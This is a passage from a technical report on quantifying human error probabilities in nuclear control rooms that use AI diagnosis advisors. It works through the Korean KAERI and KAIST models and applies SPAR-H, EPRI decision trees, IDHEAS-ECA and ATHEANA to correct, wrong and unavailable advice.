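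Real plant data would be better, but they rarely include the relevant accidents. At the rupture frequency used earlier, 2 × 10⁻³ a year per reactor, a hundred reactors would have one tube rupture about every five years. Records are more useful for ordinary faults. Ifeanyi and Coble, in *Robust Fault Detection with One-Class Training*, used sensor data from the Hope Creek nuclear plant to test whether programs could detect clogged pump screens. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes nine tasks built from an industrial plant's records, each with a known answer and some tempting mistakes. The tasks exclude all data from after the moment of the question, as any replay of old events should.

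*Plant Memory* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses equipment from maintenance records and answered 82.1% of its test questions correctly. The paper warns that accuracy on real records will be lower, because the same program generated both the test records and the answers, and calls for testing on 50 to 100 hand-labelled records from a real plant. A sample of that size would expose large errors, but by the rule of three, even 100 records without an error would not rule out an error rate of 3%.

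Testing is also limited, according to the UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, because AI applications generally lack a specification of what they should do. Defining correct advice by the success of one action supplies part of that specification, since a tester can then say whether an answer would have led the crew to generator B.

### Estimating unavailability

Operating records are much better for estimating p_U than p_W, because an advisor can break down on any day, not just during an accident. If it breaks down twice a year and each repair takes 12 hours, it is out of service for 24 of 8,760 hours, or about 0.3% of the time. The analyst would add planned maintenance and any network outages. Hwang and colleagues avoided relying on a network by running everything on one workstation. When they used a cloud model to prepare training material, one of 3,578 requests failed, but scattered errors don't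 show how often a whole service goes down.

Hardware and network data also don't capture failures in the software's output. In *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026), language models play the members of a control-room crew and another model writes a report on each run. The rest of the software could not read the report in 7 of 30 simulations of Three Mile Island and 1 of 20 simulations of Chernobyl. The paper attributes the difference to the Three Mile Island runs being longer. An advisor with the same weakness would become less available as an accident went on, even if its server kept running.

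Refusals may outnumber breakdowns. With a limit of 5% on mistaken rejections, SCOPE rejected 3.8% of the accidents it should have recognised, more than ten times the 0.3% above. In return, it rejected about 83% of unfamiliar accidents. When Aseeri lowered the limit to 1% and kept a safety margin, the method needed 222 simulated accidents to set its threshold but had only 142. It then rejected nothing, so every unfamiliar accident would have received a familiar label. Setting a very low limit on refusals can therefore raise p_W.

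### After an update

An estimate of p_W applies to the version tested, and small changes can matter. Aseeri trained SCOPE five times with different random seeds. Four versions were right at least 98% of the time, but the average was 95.2%, so the fifth was right at most about 84% of the time. When Kim and colleagues changed one mathematical function in their network, the share of steam-line breaks outside its training data that it flagged as unfamiliar fell from 99% to 38%.

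Language-model advisors have more parts that can change. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an operator assistant built so that engineers can easily replace its instructions, its tools or the model itself. Each replacement creates an advisor that nobody has tested. Hwang and colleagues found that even a setting chosen by careful testing may no longer be the best one after an update. Their model did best with handbooks divided by section before the extra training, but with fixed-length pieces afterwards.

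A plant can rerun its 300 scenarios after each update until the developers use them to improve the advisor. After that, a run with no failures no longer supports the 1% bound, and the plant needs new scenarios.

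## Has anyone built such a model for a control room?

Two South Korean groups have each built part of one. In *Condition-based Human Reliability Assessment for Digitalized Control Room* (2005), Kang, Eom and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) split a manual action by whether the crew has alarms and instrument readings, but included no branch for wrong information. In *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system* (2008), Lee, Kim and Seong at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) split a diagnosis by whether a computer advisor is right or wrong, but included no branch for missing advice. They applied their model to a steam generator tube rupture. Both groups assumed their conditional HEPs, but their calculations are detailed enough to show where a three-way model needs care.

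### When the alarms fail with the automation

At the Korean plants that Kang and colleagues studied, a digital protection system starts most emergency functions automatically. For example, it starts the auxiliary feedwater supply if the water level in a steam generator falls too low. Operators can also start the supply by hand, but they only need to if the automation has failed.

The same digital system also produces the alarms, so when it fails, the operators must act without the alarm that would normally prompt them. If broken sensors caused the failure, they have lost the readings too. The conventional assumption that the instruments and alarms work is then false, as Kang and colleagues point out.

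To find out how much this matters, they wrote an equation for a safety function that depends on a single measured quantity, such as water level. Four sensors measure it, and the automation acts if at least two of them show that it has passed its limit. The crew may have to act with at least three good readings, or with two or fewer, which Kang and colleagues considered too few for a clear decision. In neither case is there an alarm. The probability that nobody and nothing starts the function is then

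1.04 × 10⁻⁶ × (HEP with readings) + 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ × (HEP without readings)

The small multiplier is mostly the probability that the automation itself fails, which they set at one in a million. The large one comes from sensors failing together. They gave each sensor a 1% probability of failure, and 5% of those failures also affect a second sensor. Half of those also affect a third, and 90% of those affect all four. The probability that all four sensors fail is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 × 10⁻⁴, and failures of exactly three add another 0.33 × 10⁻⁴.

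Both multipliers are probabilities that the crew has to act in a given condition. Dividing each by their sum gives the branch probabilities for the cases where the crew has to act. The crew lacks readings in 99.6% of those cases, even though three or more sensors fail together on only about one occasion in 4,000. An analyst who looked at the sensors' everyday record would conclude that the crew nearly always has its readings, and would choose an HEP that fits only 0.4% of the cases where the crew has to act.

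The result depends on nobody noticing the broken sensors. Kang and colleagues chose 1% because they assumed a failed sensor could go unnoticed for a year, until the next maintenance. They note that the two HEPs would be about equally important if the plant could detect more than 99% of sensor failures.

A sensor that can be broken for months without anyone noticing probably still shows a plausible value, which makes its reading wrong rather than unavailable. The KAERI model treats information only as available or unavailable, so its human error probability (HEP) for operators without readings may be too low.

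Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* analyses the fatal crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in 2019. The left sensor measuring the aircraft's angle to the airflow read 74.5 degrees, while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The false value led an automatic system to push the nose down. It also corrupted the captain's display and set off a stall warning that lasted until the end of the flight. No alert appeared to show that the two sensors disagreed. The pilots had to correct the automation while the same faulty sensor was misleading them.

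### Several measurements instead of one

Kang and colleagues got the opposite result for functions that several measured quantities can trigger. After a small loss of coolant, any of four quantities can shut down the reactor. The crew has no readings only if all four sets of sensors fail, which has a multiplier of (2.25 × 10⁻⁴)⁴, or 2.56 × 10⁻¹⁵. The multiplier for a crew with all its readings but no alarm is about 10⁻⁶. The conventional assumption is half right in this case, because the crew almost certainly has its readings even though it has no alarms.

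Raising a probability to the fourth power is justified only if the four sets fail independently. The two multipliers would be equal if one in 225 of the shared failures in one set also disabled the other three, perhaps because the same technician had miscalibrated them all.

An AI advisor could resemble either case. It may take in hundreds of measurements but rely on one or two to tell a tube rupture from an ordinary leak, so the number of inputs is a poor guide to how easily a sensor failure could make its advice wrong.

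### The effect on core damage

Kang and colleagues also tried higher human error probabilities (HEPs) in a whole-plant risk model with about 2,500 basic events. They changed the HEPs for four signals that each depend on one measured quantity: containment spray, recirculation of cooling water, and auxiliary feedwater to each of the two steam generators. They assumed that working around the missing readings would use up half or two thirds of the time available for diagnosis, and estimated the new HEPs from a standard curve that relates diagnosis time to error.

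| Diagnosis time left | HEP, containment spray | HEP, auxiliary feedwater | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00105 | 0.00368 | 7.76 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Half | 0.0475 | 0.0629 | 8.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One third | 0.101 | 0.147 | 8.32 × 10⁻⁶ |

The HEPs for the four signals rose by factors of 17 to 96, but core damage frequency rose by only 3% or 7%, because for these actions the crew backs up automation that rarely fails. At least in the simplified tree used here, no automation isolates a generator with a broken tube, so a higher HEP for that action matters more.

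The 3% and 7% may also be underestimates. Kang and colleagues kept the conventional HEPs for all signals with several measurements, which they call an optimistic assumption, and they ignored dependence between human failures.

### Replacing the human event in each cut set

An equation is manageable for four sensors and one block of automation. A real protection system has several channels, each with its own processors and input and output modules, which creates too many possible conditions for an equation to be practical. An ordinary fault tree doesn't help much, because each basic event has one fixed probability. For example, "Operators fail to start auxiliary feedwater" has the same HEP whether the sensors work or not.

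The KAERI team's solution is condition-based HRA. It appeared in their technical report, KAERI/TR-2907/2005, and Kang and Jang (2006), in *Application of condition-based HRA method for a manual actuation*, published it in a journal. It has seven steps:

1. Look for conditions that could make the action harder.
2. Select the important ones.
3. Sort their combinations into a few groups.
4. Estimate an HEP for each group.
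5. Build the fault tree with only one human failure event for the action.
6. Have the software find the cut sets.
7. In each cut set, replace the human failure event with the version that fits the other failures there.

In the feedwater example, the important conditions are the loss of alarms and the loss of readings. One cut set combines a shared failure of the level sensors with the operators' failure to start the supply. The operators have no readings in this case, so the analyst uses the HEP without readings. Another cut set has a failed output module instead of failed sensors. The operators can still read the water level, so the analyst uses the HEP with readings. Software can substitute the appropriate HEP automatically, using simple rules about which failures appear in the cut set.

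The same procedure would work for an advisor. Suppose it relies on the radiation monitors on the steam lines, and one cut set contains a tube rupture, a failure of those monitors and a failure of the crew to isolate the generator. The analyst would replace the crew's HEP with h_W, or with h_U if the advisor shows that it has lost its data. The analyst would also use h_U in a cut set that contains the loss of the advisor's power supply. The analyst doesn't have to estimate how often these conditions occur, because the equipment failures are already in the model.

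An AI advisor can also be wrong when all the equipment is working, for example because the accident is unlike anything in its training data. No equipment failure in the cut set would reveal this, so the analyst has to add it to the fault tree as a separate event, with a probability taken from tests in which the sensors were working.

Correct advice causes a smaller problem, because it is a success and cut sets consist of failures. Kang and colleagues, who had the same problem with the automation, note that PRA software handles events such as "the automation did not fail" poorly. They suggest giving such events a probability of one when the automation is highly reliable. For an advisor, this would mean using h_C in every cut set that contains no advisor failure. If advice is correct 97% of the time, this overstates the contribution of correct advice by about 3%, which hardly matters.

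The provisional HEP in step 5 matters more because PRA software usually discards cut sets whose frequency falls below a chosen limit. If the analyst starts with an HEP of 0.005, the software may discard a cut set that step 7 would have made a hundred times as frequent. Starting with the highest of the conditional HEPs avoids this.

The fault tree also has to record common-cause failures in enough detail. If a single event stands for "some sensors have failed", analysts can't tell in step 7 whether the crew still has three good readings. Kang and colleagues note that condition-based HRA is more realistic when these failures are modelled carefully.

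### What the substitution changed

Kang and colleagues applied the method to the feedwater signal and to reactor shutdown after a small loss of coolant. They assumed that operators without alarms would have 30% of the normal diagnosis time left if they had all their readings, and 10% if they had none. For comparison, they also calculated each result with a single HEP throughout. The table gives the probability that neither the automation nor the operators produce the signal:

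| Treatment of the human failure | Auxiliary feedwater | Reactor shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| One HEP, all diagnosis time left | 2.57 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.51 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One HEP, 30% of the time left | 9.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.22 × 10⁻⁶ |
| HEP chosen for each cut set | 1.25 × 10⁻³ | 2.23 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One HEP, 10% of the time left | 3.06 × 10⁻³ | 8.96 × 10⁻⁶ |

For feedwater, condition-based HRA gives a failure probability 49 times the conventional one. Most of the increase comes from accounting for the lost alarms. A single HEP based on 30% of the diagnosis time raises the result by a factor of 36, and choosing the HEP for each cut set adds only another third. But without choosing HEPs by cut set, an analyst would have had no good way to decide between the 30% and 10% versions, whose results differ by a factor of three. Choosing them this way also moved the shared sensor failure from the second-largest cause to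 the largest, with 36% of the total.

For reactor shutdown, the split changed the result by less than 1%. Two cut sets account for 95% of the total, and the operators have their readings in both. Kang and colleagues conclude that a single HEP is adequate when one condition dominates, as long as the analyst uses the HEP for that condition.

The feedwater result doesn't fit well with the earlier equation, in which the crew lacked readings in 99.6% of the cases where it had to act. In the fault tree, cases without readings produce only about 36% of the failures, even though their HEP is roughly three times as high. The equation treats the automation as one block that fails once in a million demands, whereas in the fault tree one failed output module is enough to stop the signal. The published cut sets imply that automation failures that leave the readings intact are about six times as likely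 as the loss of the readings, while in the equation they are about 250 times less likely.

Kang and colleagues warned that the automation's own failures would matter if it failed more often than about once in 10,000 demands, and in their fault tree it does. The fault tree is more trustworthy than the equation because it includes the actual hardware. The equation still illustrates well that readings can be missing just when the crew needs them, but the 250-to-1 ratio depends on one optimistic input.

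All the human figures are guesses too. The 30% and 10% came from discussions with HRA specialists, and Kang and Jang describe the HEPs in their abstract as "simply assumed". Neither condition-based result includes the chance that operators wrongly cancel a good automatic signal, which Kang and colleagues identified but did not quantify. An advisor could make that error more likely, for instance by reporting that the signal is false.

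### A diagnosis system that is right or wrong

Lee and colleagues evaluated a package of four aids: digital displays, a fault diagnosis system, computerised procedures and a program that warns operators before they take an unsuitable action. The diagnosis system counts as an advisor in this report because it lists possible faults and their causes and leaves the decision to the operator. *Development and quantitative effect estimation of an integrated decision support system*, a KAIST thesis on a similar system, describes the diagnosis part as a combination of two kinds of neural network, so the advisor in this early work was already a form of AI.

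In the scenario, a steam generator tube breaks and the pressuriser pressure sensors have all failed from a common cause. In a simulator, the reactor did not shut down automatically and safety injection did not start. The operator has to recognise the tube rupture, shut down the reactor and isolate the damaged generator.

Lee and colleagues represented the operator's thinking as a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that change as evidence arrives. The modelled operator looks at 15 indicators, each of which is rising, falling or steady, and decides between normal operation, a loss of coolant, a tube rupture and a steam-line break. Without any aids, a skilled operator in this model assigns the tube rupture a probability of 0.9925. If that is the chance of a correct diagnosis, the chance of a wrong one is 0.75%.

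The diagnosis system then gives its own answer. Lee and colleagues' equation 6 combines the two:

P(correct diagnosis) = b_c (f_c + f_w q) + b_w f_c r

Here b_c and b_w are the probabilities that the operator's own diagnosis is correct or wrong, and f_c and f_w are the same for the system. The other two symbols describe what happens when they disagree:

| Operator alone | System | Final diagnosis |
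|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct with probability q |
| Wrong | Correct | Correct with probability r |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

q is the chance that an operator keeps a correct diagnosis despite wrong advice, and r is the chance that an operator corrects a wrong diagnosis after receiving correct advice. Lee and colleagues assumed that both were 50% for skilled operators and 30% for novices.

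For the diagnosis alone, this is the three-way formula with p_U set to zero. The HEP with correct advice, h_C, is b_w (1 − r), or about 0.004 for a skilled operator. The HEP with wrong advice, h_W, is 1 − b_c q, or about 0.50. The worked example also used 0.5, but the agreement isn't evidence for that value, because the result here follows almost entirely from assuming that q is 50%.

### When does the diagnosis system help?

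An operator without the system is correct with probability b_c. Subtracting this from equation 6, and using the fact that f_c and f_w add up to one, gives the change that the system makes:

b_w f_c r − b_c f_w (1 − q)

The first part is the operator's wrong diagnoses that the system corrects, and the second is the correct diagnoses that it spoils. The system helps only if the first part is larger, which means that

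f_w / f_c < (b_w / b_c) × r / (1 − q)

For a skilled operator, r / (1 − q) is 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so the system has to be wrong less often than the operator. On these numbers, it needs to be more than 99.25% reliable. For a novice, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. Novices make more mistakes for the system to correct, but they also accept more of its mistakes. A novice who is wrong twice as often as a skilled operator therefore needs a slightly better system.

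The break-even point also depends on q. If skilled operators never caught wrong advice, the system would have to be more than 99.6% reliable. If they caught 90% of it, 96.4% would be enough.

Lee and colleagues calculated their actual results with the full network, which also includes errors in reading indicators, following procedures and operating controls. The table shows the probability that the operator fails at each task, with conventional analogue indicators and no aid other than the diagnosis system:

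| Task and operator | Unaided | System 99.9% reliable | 99% reliable | 95% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down reactor, skilled | 0.0174 | 0.0140 | 0.0166 | 0.0292 |
| Shut down reactor, novice | 0.0233 | 0.0181 | 0.0221 | 0.0381 |
| Isolate generator, skilled | 0.0228 | 0.0179 | 0.0206 | 0.0303 |
| Isolate generator, novice | 0.0290 | 0.0232 | 0.0274 | 0.0412 |

In every row, the system helps when it is 99.9% reliable, helps a little at 99% and does harm at 95%. Linear interpolation puts the break-even point between about 98% and 99%. The neural networks in the previous section diagnosed roughly 95% to 97% of simulated accidents correctly, so under this model most of these networks would make an operator more likely to fail.

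Equation 6 does not reproduce these figures exactly. With a 99% reliable system, it predicts slightly more wrong diagnoses by skilled operators, whereas the table shows slightly fewer failures to shut down the reactor. At 95%, it predicts an increase of about 0.021, but the table shows 0.012. The system's errors have only about 60% as much effect in the full network as in the equation. The inequality is therefore a good guide to which factors matter and roughly how reliable a system has to be, but it does not replace the full calculation.

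A diagnosis system can also reduce only part of the unaided failure probability. For a skilled operator shutting down the reactor, wrong diagnosis accounts for about 0.0075 of the total 0.0174. The remaining 0.01 matches the probability that Lee and colleagues gave to missing a step in a long written procedure. Computerised procedures alone lowered the total to 0.0139, about as much as a diagnosis system with 99.9% reliability did.

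The best result came from combining digital indicators, computerised procedures and a 99.9% reliable diagnosis system, which gave a skilled operator a 0.0050 probability of failing to shut down the reactor. With a 95% reliable diagnosis system in the same package, the probability was 0.0195, which is worse than with no aids or with the procedures alone.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Lee and colleagues modelled one operator, although they note that a real control room has more than three. A second operator could make wrong advice less dangerous. If the second operator independently caught half of the errors that the first one missed, q and r would both rise from 50% to 75%, and a system with 97.8% reliability would break even. But the second operator may be looking at the same screen and make the same mistake, and then there would be little gain.

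The equation also requires the operator to reach a diagnosis before considering the system's answer. In a real disturbance, the advice may be on the screen before anyone has finished reading the instruments. The operator then has no correct diagnosis to defend, and q becomes the chance of finding an error they had little reason to look for. That chance could easily be lower than 50%. It is also likely to differ between a system that fails once in 20 cases and one that fails once in 1,000, because people may check the more reliable system less. Lee and colleagues assumed it was the same for both.

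The missing third branch turns out to be easy to add. Suppose the system gives no answer with probability f_u, and the operator then does as well as if there had never been a system. The term b_c f_u joins equation 6, but when b_c is subtracted to find the change, f_u disappears:

b_c (f_c + f_w q + f_u) + b_w f_c r − b_c = b_w f_c r − b_c f_w (1 − q)

Whether the system helps therefore still depends on the ratio of wrong to correct answers, not on how often it answers. A system that is correct 89.5% of the time, wrong 0.5% and gives no answer the other 10% would still help a skilled operator. If operators have lost practice and do worse when the system gives no answer than they once did unaided, the analyst has to subtract f_u (h_U − h_0) from the benefit.

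The most serious problem is that the diagnosis system's reliability is fixed. The scenario includes a common-cause failure of the pressure sensors, which the operator in the model has to cope with. The diagnosis system also uses plant measurements, but the model keeps its reliability at 99.9%, 99% or 95% despite the sensor failure.

Suppose that a system that is 99% reliable overall is only 90% reliable when the pressure readings are false. The 90% is invented, but with it, equation 6 gives a skilled operator's chance of a wrong diagnosis as about 5.4% instead of 0.75%, seven times the chance without the system. The equation also assumes that the system is equally likely to be correct whether or not the operator is. If the two tend to fail together, the benefit is smaller still.

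Condition-based HRA offers a way to fix this. In a cut set where the pressure sensors have failed, the analyst could replace the advisor's reliability as well as the crew's HEP, using tests in which those sensors had failed. This would combine the KAERI team's attention to equipment with the KAIST team's separation of right and wrong advice. It would also need accuracy tests for each important sensor failure, much more testing than developers usually report.

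### Did anyone measure the missing numbers?

The KAIST researchers ran an experiment, but it could not supply q or r. In *Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems*, Lee and Seong asked 17 graduate students in nuclear engineering to diagnose accidents on a small simulator. Without aids, the students made an average of 0.88 diagnosis errors in eight events. The average was 0.65 with the diagnosis system, 0.59 with a better alarm display, and 0.47 with both.

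Across all 17 students, that is about 15 errors without aids and 11 with the diagnosis system. A difference of four errors in 136 diagnoses is too small to be very informative. If the system was always correct, it corrected about a quarter of the wrong diagnoses, so r would be near 25%. If it was sometimes wrong, r must have been higher to produce the same result. Lee and Seong did not separate the cases with correct advice from those with wrong advice, so their results cannot show which was the case and cannot be used to estimate q.

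Lee and Seong's later journal article, *Experimental Investigation into the Effects of Decision Support Systems on Operator Performance* (2009), reports that the aids reduced both errors and workload, most clearly when the operator had a lot of information to handle. This is encouraging for aids that work, but an analyst also needs to know what happens when they fail.

### Later work

Shin, Lee and Shin (2022), in *A novel approach for quantitative importance analysis of DI&C systems in NPP*, argue that HRA needs to take account of whether the instruments and controls are sound. The KAERI report made the same case 17 years earlier. The 2022 method avoids failure probabilities because reliable data on digital components are hard to get. Instead, it weights each component, which helps to rank components by importance but does not produce an HEP.

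Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, also finds too little work on AI failure and human error in combination in process plants, and uses a Bayesian network to model both. But Wen uses "AI" mainly to mean automatic control with a person standing by, so the work is closer to the KAERI model than to a model of advice.

Wen's typical failure probabilities, 0.01 for a control loop and 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm, show why the KAERI result matters outside nuclear power. Process engineers commonly multiply such values if the safeguards are independent, which here gives 0.001. But if half of the control-loop failures come from a sensor that also triggers the alarm, and the operator never responds in those cases, the combined probability is 0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.0055, more than five times as high.

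No published control-room model seems to have all three branches and measured probabilities. In 2026, Jafarli and Al-Douri still listed three tasks as future work: defining the ways AI systems fail, estimating how often they fail, and combining the results with HRA.

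## Can existing human reliability methods supply the conditional error probabilities?

The two Korean groups assumed their conditional error probabilities. An analyst today would more likely take them from an established human reliability method. Four common methods cover missing or misleading information, but none has a category for AI advice, so the analyst has to choose the closest existing one.

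SPAR-H is a quick worksheet method that starts from a standard HEP and multiplies it by eight performance shaping factors. EPRI's cause-based decision trees are eight short series of questions, one for each way a diagnosis can go wrong. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, gives separate HEPs for mental tasks such as understanding a situation and deciding what to do. In ATHEANA, experts judge the HEP in each context.

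| Method | Correct advice | Wrong advice | Unavailable advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | Good interface, × 0.5 | Misleading information, × 50 | Nominal interface, × 1, or missing information, × 50 |
| Cause-based decision trees | Negligible | 0.003, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | Negligible if the instruments work |
| IDHEAS-ECA | Nothing added | 0.3 each for understanding and deciding | Up to 0.2 each for understanding and deciding |
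| ATHEANA | Expert judgement | Expert judgement | Expert judgement |

### The tube rupture in SPAR-H

SPAR-H starts from a human error probability of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) advise analysts to include both diagnosis and action by default, and to change the multiplier for a performance shaping factor only if that factor significantly affects performance.

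Suppose that stress is high because plant safety is at stake (× 2), and that the diagnosis is moderately complex because a tube rupture can look like an ordinary leak (× 2). Time, training, procedures, fitness for duty and work processes all stay at × 1. For the action, only stress matters. The three branches then differ only in the interface factor:

| | No advisor | Correct | Wrong | Unavailable |
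|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting HEP for diagnosis | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stress | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Complexity | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Interface | × 1 | × 0.5 | × 50 | × 1 |
| Product of the multipliers | 4 | 2 | 200 | 4 |
| HEP for diagnosis | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.669 | 0.04 |
| HEP for action | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.671 | 0.042 |

With wrong advice, simple multiplication would give 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more multipliers are above one, SPAR-H uses this formula instead:

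HEP = N × F / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

N is the starting HEP and F is the product of the multipliers, so the result here is 2 / 2.99 = 0.669. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by F instead of the probability, so the result can never exceed one. In this case, odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99, or 200 failures in 299 attempts.

The three-factor rule can give an easier task a higher error probability. If the diagnosis were simple, only stress and the interface would have multipliers above one, so the analyst would multiply normally and get 0.01 × 100 = 1, meaning the crew would be certain to fail. Using the formula anyway gives a more sensible 0.50.

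With the branch probabilities from the worked example (0.97, 0.02 and 0.01), the overall HEP is 0.035, which is 16% lower than without the advisor. But an analyst could reasonably have chosen other ratings:

| Change of rating | Conditional HEP | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.035 |
| Correct advice makes the diagnosis obvious (complexity × 0.1, interface × 1) | h_C = 0.004 | 0.018 |
| Wrong advice counts as a poor interface (× 10) | h_W = 0.29 | 0.028 |
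| A blank screen counts as missing information (× 50) | h_U = 0.67 | 0.041 |

In the last row, the advisor's benefit almost disappears. SPAR-H has one level for both missing and misleading information, so a literal reading gives a blank screen the same multiplier as wrong advice. That is hard to defend while the crew still has its instruments, so a multiplier of 1 is the better choice. If the crew has lost practice, the analyst could rate its training as low, but that multiplies the HEP by ten. SPAR-H has no way to represent the 50% increase that the worked example assumed when the advisor is unavailable.

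The time factor can matter even more. Boring and Gertman list multipliers of 0.1 for extra time and 0.01 for expansive time. Applying the second to a crew with three hours would lower h_W from 0.67 to 0.022. That reduction may not be justified, because extra time helps only if the crew uses it to reconsider, and a crew that has accepted generator A may see no reason to. Whaley and colleagues allow no credit for extra time unless the analyst has estimated how long the diagnosis takes. For the wrong branch, that estimate should include the time a crew needs to start doubting the advice.

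### How much does preparation help?

EPRI's guide to choosing a method, which Boring and Gertman reproduce, recommends the cause-based decision trees for isolating a ruptured steam generator. The tree for misleading information is the most useful here because the error probability it gives depends on how well the plant has prepared the crew. The table below applies this tree to wrong advice. Its other numbers come from the original worked example, in which a crew without an advisor fails 2% of the time.

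| Preparation | h_W | Overall HEP |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure warns of the difference or explains what to do about it | 0.003 | 0.0052 |
| No warning, but the crew has practised this situation in a simulator | 0.01 | 0.0054 |
| Only general training that should help the crew recognise a wrong cue | 0.1 | 0.0072 |
| None of these | 1 | 0.0252 |

An advisor that cuts failures by nearly two thirds for a crew with general training would therefore increase them by a quarter for a crew with no training. The first two rows are probably too optimistic for AI. They suit a known problem, such as a level gauge that reads high when the containment is hot, where the procedure can name the gauge and give an alternative. A plant can't write that kind of warning for a mistake nobody has foreseen, and a general notice that AI can be wrong doesn't tell the crew what to do.

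A separate tree covers unavailable data. Its values rise from negligible through 0.0015, 0.05 and 0.5 to near-certain failure as the readings get worse and the crew has less warning or training. If the advisor's screen is blank but the instruments work, the value is negligible. The trees therefore separate wrong advice from missing advice much better than SPAR-H does. If the advice is correct, these two trees contribute almost nothing, and h_C comes from the other six. For example, the chance of missing the relevant step in the procedure is at least 0.001.

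One of those six trees covers crews that deliberately depart from their instructions. If a crew doubts an instruction, expects harm from following it and sees a reasonable alternative, its chance of departing from the instruction is 0.5 where the plant enforces strict compliance, and 1 where it doesn't. An analyst could use this tree for crews that override correct advice, since isolating a steam generator has drawbacks and advice is not an order. But the tree doesn't show how often crews would doubt correct advice.

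IDHEAS-ECA gives less credit for preparation. The NRC's guidance for the method assigns misleading key information an HEP of 0.3 for understanding and another 0.3 for deciding. If a task involves both, the chance of failing at least one is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, even for a well-prepared crew. If the procedures don't tell the crew to look for confirming data, the method multiplies these values by 30, which makes failure certain. The two methods' estimates therefore match for unprepared crews, but differ by a factor of five for crews with general training and by a factor of about 50 for crews that have practised the exact situation.

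In IDHEAS-ECA, an analyst can't reduce the HEP directly because the advice is correct, since none of the method's multipliers is below one. The analyst has to show that the advisor removes a difficulty. For example, the HEP for understanding a situation is 0.05 with 11 to 15 messages to decipher and 0.01 with fewer than 11. If an alarm filter cuts the number from 14 to eight, the analyst can therefore claim a fivefold reduction in HEP.

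For unavailable advice, the best match is a level where the primary source of information is missing and the secondary source has lower resolution. This level gives error probabilities of 0.005 each for understanding and deciding, or about 0.01 in total. It could describe a crew that has come to treat the advisor as its main source, although the crew's instruments may well be more detailed than the advice.

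### Is a wrong recommendation like a misleading gauge?

All of these values for wrong advice rest on an analogy with misleading instruments. The analogy has some merit, since in both cases the crew sees something false on a display and has to recognise that it is false. But the crew still has to interpret a single gauge reading alongside others, whereas it can accept an advisor's conclusion without looking at any readings.

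The instruments may all still read correctly when the AI's recommendation is wrong. If the AI wrongly identifies generator A as the faulty one, for example, the radiation monitor on generator B may still show that the fault is there. When the only gauge for a quantity is wrong, the crew may have nothing to compare it with. Wrong advice should therefore be easier to detect than a misleading gauge if the crew checks the instruments, but more dangerous if it doesn't.

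IDHEAS-ECA has several categories that could apply, and the choice between them depends largely on whether the crew checks:

| How the analyst classifies the wrong advice | HEP for understanding |
|---|---|
| Key information is misleading | 0.3 |
| Cues or symptoms conflict | 0.1 |
| The source could be unreliable, and the crew is likely to recognise this | 0.05 |
| The crew has a bias towards the wrong strategy | 0.026 |

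An earlier version of the method has two closer matches. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) lists dismissing critical data and ending the search for data too early as separate ways for a crew to fail. A crew dismisses critical data if it sees the radiation alarm on B and explains it away, and it ends the search too early if it stops looking once the advisor has named A.

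Advisors may also give reasons. A false reason gives the crew something to check, but a plausible one can make a wrong answer more convincing. None of the four methods has a value for either effect.

The advisor's record of being right is probably the biggest difference. Suppose that there are two steam generators, each equally likely to be leaking. The crew's own reading of the instruments identifies the right one 90% of the time and the advisor does so 98% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the advisor is right in

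0.98 × 0.1 / (0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 84%

of cases. A crew that knew only these figures would be sensible to follow the advisor, and would then fail every time the advice was wrong. To justify overruling it, the crew's own reading would have to be more than 98% reliable. So h_W may rise as advisors improve, even if crews stay just as attentive.

ATHEANA's basic premise, as Boring and Gertman describe it, is that people behave rationally even when their reasons are wrong, and that some contexts make the wrong response look correct. *Report 5* treats an AI recommendation that makes a wrong action look right as a new context of this kind. An analyst using ATHEANA would ask what the crew sees, what it has learned to expect from the advisor, and why following the advice would seem reasonable. These are better questions than whether the interface is good or poor, but ATHEANA has no table of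 HEPs to go with them.

### Values that predate AI advisors

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that analysts could fit AI into existing methods by including it in the interface, task complexity or training factor. If people come to regard an AI system as more like a person than a piece of software, analysts could include it under teamwork. They consider this approach workable but limited, because nobody set the values in these methods with AI in mind.

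The choice of factor has a large effect on the error probability. The next table shows the result of applying each suggested factor to the wrong-advice branch of the SPAR-H example. SPAR-H has no teamwork factor, so the table uses the nearest equivalent, work processes.

| Factor used for wrong advice | Multiplier | h_W |
|---|---|---|
| Interface, misleading | 50 | 0.67 |
| Training, low | 10 | 0.29 |
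| Complexity, high instead of moderate | 5 instead of 2 | 0.10 |
| Work processes, poor | 2 | 0.08 |

The teamwork option is weak in IDHEAS-ECA too. *Report 5* considers IDHEAS-ECA the most natural method to extend, partly because it already covers teamwork. But the method's multipliers for an inadequate team and for poor command and control are only 2 and 1.5. They might represent the difficulty of working with an awkward advisor, but applied to the method's lowest HEP for understanding, 0.001, they give a probability far too low to represent a crew that has accepted the wrong answer.

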